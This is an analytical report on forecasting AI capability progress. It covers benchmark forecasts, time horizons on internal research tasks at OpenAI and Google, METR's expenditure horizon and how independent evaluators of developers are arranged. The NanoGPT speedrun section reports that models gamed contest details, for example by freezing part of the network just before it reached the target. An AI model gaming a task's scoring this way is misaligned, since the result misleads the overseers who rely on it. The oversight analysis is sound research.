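The worst route had 2.4 times the error of the best, even though straight lines explained more than 91% of the variation for each of the four links between the inputs and the ability measures. A close fit to past data was therefore a poor guide to which route would forecast well.

The 8.2-point error is probably an underestimate, because choosing the best of six routes on the same data favours one that did well by chance. Some test periods were also as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

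### The forecasts for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts on release date and Arena ratings, since nearly all frontier models have both. They predicted results on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity problems) and RE-Bench (METR's research engineering tasks).

The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple harness, and the high-elicitation ones use the best public results. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

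| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Target | Predicted date for the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 (expert level) | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

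The target dates assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench.

Claude Opus 4.5 set a SWE-bench Verified record of 79.2% in November 2025, according to *The November Revolution*, a self-published account from Zero Shot Press. If that figure is about right, the high-elicitation forecast was roughly 8 points too high, which is within the method's backtest error of 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method did not account for reasoning models.

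The benchmark itself may explain the surprise. Their curve assumes that a perfect model scores 100%, but the benchmark's faulty tests may limit one to about 84%. Multiplying the forecast by 0.84 gives 73%, which would make it too low instead of too high. (Refitting the whole curve with a lower ceiling would be a better correction.)

Another difficulty is that OpenAI had rejected the benchmark as a measure of coding ability a month before the forecast date for 90%. Costa argues that a dated forecast must specify what it is about, what drives progress and what counts as reaching the threshold. It should also specify what happens if the test is corrected or retired.

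Settling the 54% forecast would require running the same simple harness, with its limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, on the models available in January 2026, so a leaderboard record cannot settle it.

### Why one correct forecast proves little

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. For well-calibrated 95% intervals, it should be about 95%. High coverage is easy to achieve with wide intervals, so width matters too. The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, so an outcome inside it would be weak evidence that the method works.

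One success also does little to distinguish a good forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose one forecaster's 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time and another's only 60% of the time. If you are equally likely to be dealing with either forecaster, one success raises the probability that it is the better one to 61%. Ten independent successes in a row would raise it to 99%.

Showing that coverage is at least 95% takes much longer. After ten straight successes, a true miss rate of 26% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 straight successes.

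Forecasts of AI progress are rarely independent of each other. All three of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts depend on the same trend in Arena ratings, so an unexpected change of pace would probably make them all wrong.

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Surveys about distant events are especially hard to grade. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Even before these forecasts can be scored, repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest that the researchers had underestimated progress, because well-calibrated forecasters should revise in either direction about equally often. A single revision doesn't establish this,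 and Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

A detailed scenario can look right on one measure and wrong on another. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up AI research. When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, thezvi wrote that this was several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's forecast for the length of tasks AI can complete seems far too high compared with real work.

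### Test horizons and real research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared test-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google in November 2026. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

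Naam estimated test-based horizons using a rule of thumb that each gain of about five ECI points doubles METR's 80% horizon. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He found that the horizon in the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long.

The multiples of 33 and 41 depend on extrapolation. They imply test horizons of roughly nine and six hours, but the longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead would reduce the multiples to about 15 and 27. Newer models can probably do better than Mythos Preview, so these smaller figures may understate the gap.

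Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than test trends predicted. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides enough data for a rough check. It gives success rates for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. If the typical lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic curve implies these horizons:

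| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | +23 points |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | +22 points |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days METR estimates for models released since 2023. The 80% horizon barely moved. These results support Naam's claim about 80% success, but not a general claim that progress on real work is much slower than progress on tests.

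Even the 80% result is fragile, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The two data points for each month imply that the curve became flatter between March and October. If it had the same slope in both months, both horizons would have roughly quadrupled, which means doubling every three and a half months. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since his figure includes an adjustment that this one does not.)

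### Whether the horizons are comparable

The gap may exist partly because the two horizons count different people's time. METR's task times reflect people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, the same ratio would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. METR's tasks are also artificial, which could explain some of the rest.

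OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to its agents instead of using a fixed set. OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. If requests were split evenly between these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of requests, the rate would rise to 63% even if the agents did not improve. Researchers may also give better agents harder problems, which would lower the success rate.

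The scoring is also less certain than METR's. In its September edition, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, left out uncertain outcomes and relied on estimated task lengths. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that edition, but the November headline figures count tasks that agents completed on their own. An analyst should therefore not join the two editions into one series.

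According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini Argon, but it covers only one period and so cannot show a trend.

These problems make the exact multiples unreliable, but they don't undermine Naam's main point that an eight-hour test horizon is poor evidence that an AI company can hand a model eight hours of an experienced researcher's work. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who used METR's horizons and the ECI to argue for very short timelines. The chart is a good reason to doubt that test horizons translate directly into automated research, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks rose quickly.

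Naam also mentions the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The economists did not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon doesn't specify how much a model may spend on a task. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The model achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure assumes that returns diminish faster for the model. Once that stops being true, the curves of improvement against spending may never cross, in which case the horizon is undefined.

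METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 140 hours in total and improved speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the interviews. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

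Six models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran their solutions to remove gains due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no gains, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

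The results depend heavily on the human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the models reverses in the first row, and the $14,400 in the last row exceeds the planned budget. The true human cost may also be well above $2,500, which would make the models look better. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion, which METR's estimate leaves out. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews.

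METR's accounting is also biased in the other direction, because it includes the cost of the models' experiments but leaves out the contestants' computing costs. The experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the models' costs in most runs. METR considered the contestants' computing costs modest, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor over all their records. It also thought a more efficient harness would lower the models' costs without greatly changing their horizons.

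The speedrun's maintainer judged that only 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5 came from changes worth accepting. Other changes exploited details of the contest, such as by freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. The total human effort behind the speedrun was worth about $250,000, so METR concluded that AI working alone had contributed little to its progress so far.

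Other evidence suggests that AI is very cheap for work it can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a model may make easy improvements cheaply and then gain little from further spending. But we can't tell from one contest when extra spending stops helping much in other research. METR also did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's article on the new measure.

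### Research without an automatic score

The speedrun suits AI because success is measured by time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment on work that is harder to measure. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

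The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their API budget unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped unless they had also worked differently. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, the results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents do some parts of research well and others badly.

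### From activity to results

Autonomous success rates don't measure the value of people and AI working together. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are useful even when they need help, although answers about a hypothetical trade are weaker evidence than measured output.

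Infobae reports that agents at OpenAI worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. Progress in capabilities looks much more modest over a longer period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison can't show how much the extra agent activity contributed, because most of it came late in the period and research takes time to improve a finished model.

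There is also a simple reason to expect results to grow less than activity. If agents make a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If 60% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

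Ideas may be part of that bottleneck. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change.

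## What a published, repeatable method requires

Other people can check a capability trend only if they know what it measures, which models it leaves out and what result would have counted against it. Analysts can easily adjust these choices afterwards, so a repeatable study publishes them before the results come in. Costa lists six things that a dated forecast should report:

1. The quantity it predicts and the population it covers.
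2. The benchmark, its version, the history of its tasks and the method of linking versions.
3. The exact model, harness, tools, grader and inference budget.
4. The models that have both the predictor and the outcome, and the treatment of missing values.
5. The origin of each result, any sources that depend on one another, and any independent replications.
6. A backtest whose rules the forecaster fixed in advance.

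This list covers how to report a forecast, but a research group also needs to know how to run the study. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies much of the statistics. The protocol below combines this list and the guide with earlier proposals. The last column is a new synthesis, and no group has tried the whole protocol.

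| Step | Published basis | New synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the quantity | Costa; Keller and colleagues | The smallest change of pace worth detecting |
| 2. Fix which models count | Epoch AI's series of main releases from three developers | Rules for withdrawn and unreleased models |
| 3. Fix harness and budget | Costa; McFadyen and colleagues | A spending cap on each run |
| 4. Rerun a panel of open-weight models | Costa | Using the panel to detect changes in the test software |
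| 5. Reserve anchor tasks | Costa; Habba and colleagues | A timetable for replacing tasks |
| 6. Publish code, results per task and a log of changes | Costa | Publishing retired tasks in full |
| 7. Register the trend test | Standard practice in clinical trials | Putting the bend at the date of registration |
| 8. Score past forecasts | Costa | The choice of scoring rule |

### Stating the quantity

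If a model solves half of a 120-task test, that result could describe its performance on those 120 tasks or on all the similar tasks that somebody might have written. Keller and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A claim that models are getting better at repairing software is about generalized accuracy, which is harder to measure.

If $V_b$ is the variation between tasks, $V_w$ the variation between runs of the same task, $n$ the number of tasks and $r$ the runs per task, the standard errors are

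$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{nr}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/r}{n}}$$

If a model always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has even odds on the rest, much as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks, $V_b$ is 0.167 and $V_w$ is 0.083:

| Design | Total runs | Error for these tasks | Error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
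| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 120 | 2.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 120 tasks, 5 runs each | 600 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 600 tasks, 1 run each | 600 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |

Adding tasks therefore strengthens a general claim much more than adding runs per task. A group still needs some repeat runs, because with only one run per task it cannot separate variation between runs from variation between tasks.

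NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, describes results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The guide recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which is close to IRT but treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. This method usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. It also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, those estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so a group should not rely on its question writers' labels to build a scale.

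If the quantity includes a comparison with people, human performance needs to be measured as carefully as the models' performance, and a single old score labelled "human level" is not enough. Costa, citing a 2025 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues on human baselines, asks testers to define the participants and their expertise, match their tools and time to the models', and keep repeated attempts. Testers should also report the uncertainty and any exclusions.

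### Models, software and tasks

The rule for including models must be strict enough that two people applying it would pick the same ones. For example, a group could take every main numbered release from three named developers, test it within two weeks at the highest reasoning setting available to ordinary customers, and record the dated version. If a developer has withdrawn an older model, the group takes the nearest earlier release still available. Unreleased models go in a separate series because including them can change the result. Anthropic's system card put its acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 with the unreleased models included.

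A small group can use an existing test harness instead of writing its own. For example, METR's *Featured Research* page lists Hawk, an open-source platform for running agent tests at scale. The group should keep using the same version of the harness. It should also keep the questions in the same order, since Costa cites evidence that repeated measurements of models' behaviour change with question order and conversation history.

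The open-weight panel is meant to catch unintended changes. A downloaded model's weights stay the same, so if its score on unchanged tasks shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the software, hosting or grading has changed. The panel's models also can't have learned tasks that leaked after they were trained. If a new model does unexpectedly well on old tasks compared with fresh ones of similar difficulty, a leak is a likely explanation.

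Costa's package is a reasonable pattern for publication. It has 26 data tables, a verification log for his 27 sources, and one entry point that rebuilds the figures and the paper. A tracking group would add a dated entry for every change to a task, a grader or a past score.

Registration means depositing the exact trend test, with a date stamp, before testing any new model. The group can choose the registration date itself as the bend:

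$$C = a + bt + c\,\max(t, 0) + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is a model's measured ability, $t$ is its release date in years after registration, $b$ is the old pace and $c$ is the change in pace. Because the bend is fixed at the registration date, nobody can move it to wherever the data look most dramatic. But if the pace really changes six months later, the estimate will understate the change.

Finally, Costa asks for either interval coverage or a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For a 90% interval, one such rule sets a penalty equal to the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome is 163, a forecast of 150 to 160 gets a penalty of 70, and a forecast of 140 to 170 gets 30. If the outcome is 155, both intervals contain it, and the narrower one does better, with a penalty of 10 against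 30.

### A two-year example

Suppose three people want to know whether models' ability to repair unfamiliar software is improving at a steady pace. They use a scale like the ECI, with a logistic slope of 0.2 per point, and expect models to gain 14 points a year. At that pace, if current models solved 10% of a set of equally hard tasks, models released two years later would solve 97%, so a fixed set would become too easy to measure much further progress.

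The benchmark starts with 120 tasks spread evenly over 40 points of difficulty. Every six months, 30 harder tasks replace the 30 easiest. Consecutive editions share 90 anchor tasks, and the first and fourth still share 30, which allows a direct check on the chain of links between them. Two years of editions require 210 tasks in total.

The group tests 12 models released in the two years before registration and 12 released in the two years after, about one every two months in each period. The panel consists of eight open-weight models. After each revision, the group replaces the weakest with a newer one so that the panel does not end up failing everything.

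| | Models | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older releases | 12 | 120 | 3 | 4,320 |
| New releases | 12 | 120 | 3 | 4,320 |
| Open-weight panel, four editions | 8 each time | 120 | 3 | 11,520 |
| Best closed models on new tasks, three revisions | 4 each time | 30 | 3 | 1,080 |
| Total | | | | 21,240 |

Seven panel models shared between editions would be enough to detect a software change that moved all their scores by 2 to 3 points, assuming scores vary between runs as much as in the earlier table. Seven would be too few to link the editions by themselves, since detecting a 10% stretch between METR's two versions would take about 31 models. The link therefore relies mainly on the 90 anchor tasks.

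The cost per run is the least certain input. If a task takes a person two hours, it costs $300 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Redwood Research estimates that a model costs 3% as much as a person on tasks at the model's 50% horizon. At that ratio, each run would cost $9 and all the runs about $191,000. Failed runs often use up their whole budget, so a cap of $30 per run is sensible, and it would limit the total to $637,000.

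Three human attempts on each of 60 tasks would add $54,000. The other figures are assumptions with no published basis: $252,000 for writing and checking the tasks, at eight hours each, and $900,000 for three salaries. At $9 per run, the total is about $1.4 million. For comparison, METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026.

The smallest rise in pace that the group would have an 80% chance of detecting depends on the scatter of models around the trend:

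| | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 56% | 112% |
| After two years | 30% | 60% |
| After two years, if the old trend were known exactly | 10% | 20% |

So the group would probably notice an acceleration as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, within a year if the scatter is small and within two years if it is large. It would most likely miss a change from 14 to 16 points a year, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the old trend well, as the last row shows.

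In this design, measurement error is roughly 1 point and total scatter is 2 points, so quadrupling the number of tasks would lower the total only to about 1.8. Doubling the number of models would lower the smallest detectable rise from 30% to about 20%, at a cost of about $78,000 in extra runs. But this requires enough suitable releases from other developers, whose models may share methods or data, making the gain smaller.

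Costa also identifies nine design requirements that recur in the literature. The example fully meets only three: a common scale with anchors, a repeated open-weight panel and a supply of fresh tasks. It shows little about how scores change with better elicitation, more resources or longer tasks, and it lacks field experiments, tests of transfer to novel situations and replication by other laboratories. I would fund replication next, because so much of the existing record comes from one organisation.

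### Hidden tasks and outside checks

Hidden tasks stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot rerun them to check the results. Sarma and colleagues favour held-out test sets under strict access controls, which protect the tasks but do not solve this problem.

The timetable for retiring tasks partly solves this problem. If the group publishes tasks as it retires them, 90 of the 210 are public by the end of the example. Anyone can then run the open-weight models on those tasks and compare each result with the published one. For the tasks still in use, a second organisation could rerun a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

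Keeping tasks secret also takes work. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models at the most restricted level. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A three-person group would be an easier target, which is another reason to use each hidden task only briefly.

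### Commercial secrecy and METR's rules

A group that tests only public models can publish nearly everything. Publishing is harder when the models are unreleased, because the developer controls the data and may object to disclosure, as Anthropic did.

METR set out its approach to such work on 14 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report followed this approach to redactions. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

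Readers then know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't test them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that more of the evidence itself should be public. She says the term "auditing" implies settled methods and standardised claims, which the study of loss-of-control risk doesn't have yet. An accountant can keep the books private because people agree on how to check them, but when the method is disputed, other researchers need the data to find its mistakes.

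This argument is persuasive for measurements of pace. Before the work starts, the evaluator and the developer could agree on a minimum table to publish, containing, for example, dates, codenames and scores with their errors. Publishing it late would reduce the commercial harm, but if a doubling of pace took six months to detect, a further six-month delay would mean the public learned of it only after a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest overcoming developers' reluctance to disclose alone through industry commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange. If several developers published the same table on the same day, none would bear the commercial harm alone.

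### Embedded evaluators and independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside teams with continuing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training. OpenAI made a similar commitment. The evaluators' job does not explicitly include measuring the pace of progress, and McCandlish said METR's study of acceleration was separate from it.

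By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None named |
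| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The difference between the first and second tiers matters most for a published trend, because a developer that can block publication can allow only flattering results to appear. Publishing a series that leaves out the bad years is worse than publishing no series.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors would have to step aside over some ties of this kind.

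METR takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, which guards against the more obvious conflict of interest. Other arrangements have weaker safeguards. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another embedded evaluator, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

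An evaluator's dependence on developers for access can affect its results even if they don't pay it. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. That may be a fair concession for access to sensitive data, but a trajectory is often meant to compare developers. According to a reader's comment on the report, one of its footnotes states that companies could leave the exercise silently. A protocol should require the evaluator to name every company that agreed to take part, including those that later withdrew.

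METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The three done without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models. Independent testing is clearly possible, but METR's published examples mostly cover models that anyone can download. A group that pays for its own runs, as in the two-year example, could track public models without needing favours, but money would not get it access to unreleased ones.

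### Who could run the programme

| Institution | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models, compute records and early results | They choose what to publish about themselves |
| Non-profits | Experience with long series, and freedom to publish on public models | Reliance on donors, and on developers for internal data |
| State institutes | Public money, secure facilities and some access before release | Priorities can change with the government, and some results stay secret |
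| Universities | Open methods, statistical expertise and peer review | Short grants, staff turnover and little internal access |
| International AI Safety Report | Wide international standing | It reviews evidence and does not run tests |

State institutes have already done parts of the work. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation included held-out tasks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST is also drafting a companion guide, AI 800-2, on running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment also contributes findings on the reliability of AI agents, an example of what universities can add without privileged access.

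Sarma and colleagues want this capacity spread across several institutions, so that it survives the loss of any one. A non-profit or university could run the public series, and a state institute could hold a copy of the hidden tasks and repeat a sample of the runs. Developers would supply internal scores in the agreed table, and these would be kept separate from the public series. The International AI Safety Report could be used to report the results to governments, but it is published too slowly to be the only outlet.

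An institution that confirms a result should not share methods or funding with the one that produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute partners with and funds METR, and uses METR's time-horizon method for its cyber tests. Agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than agreement between METR and a university group with its own tasks, harness and funding source.
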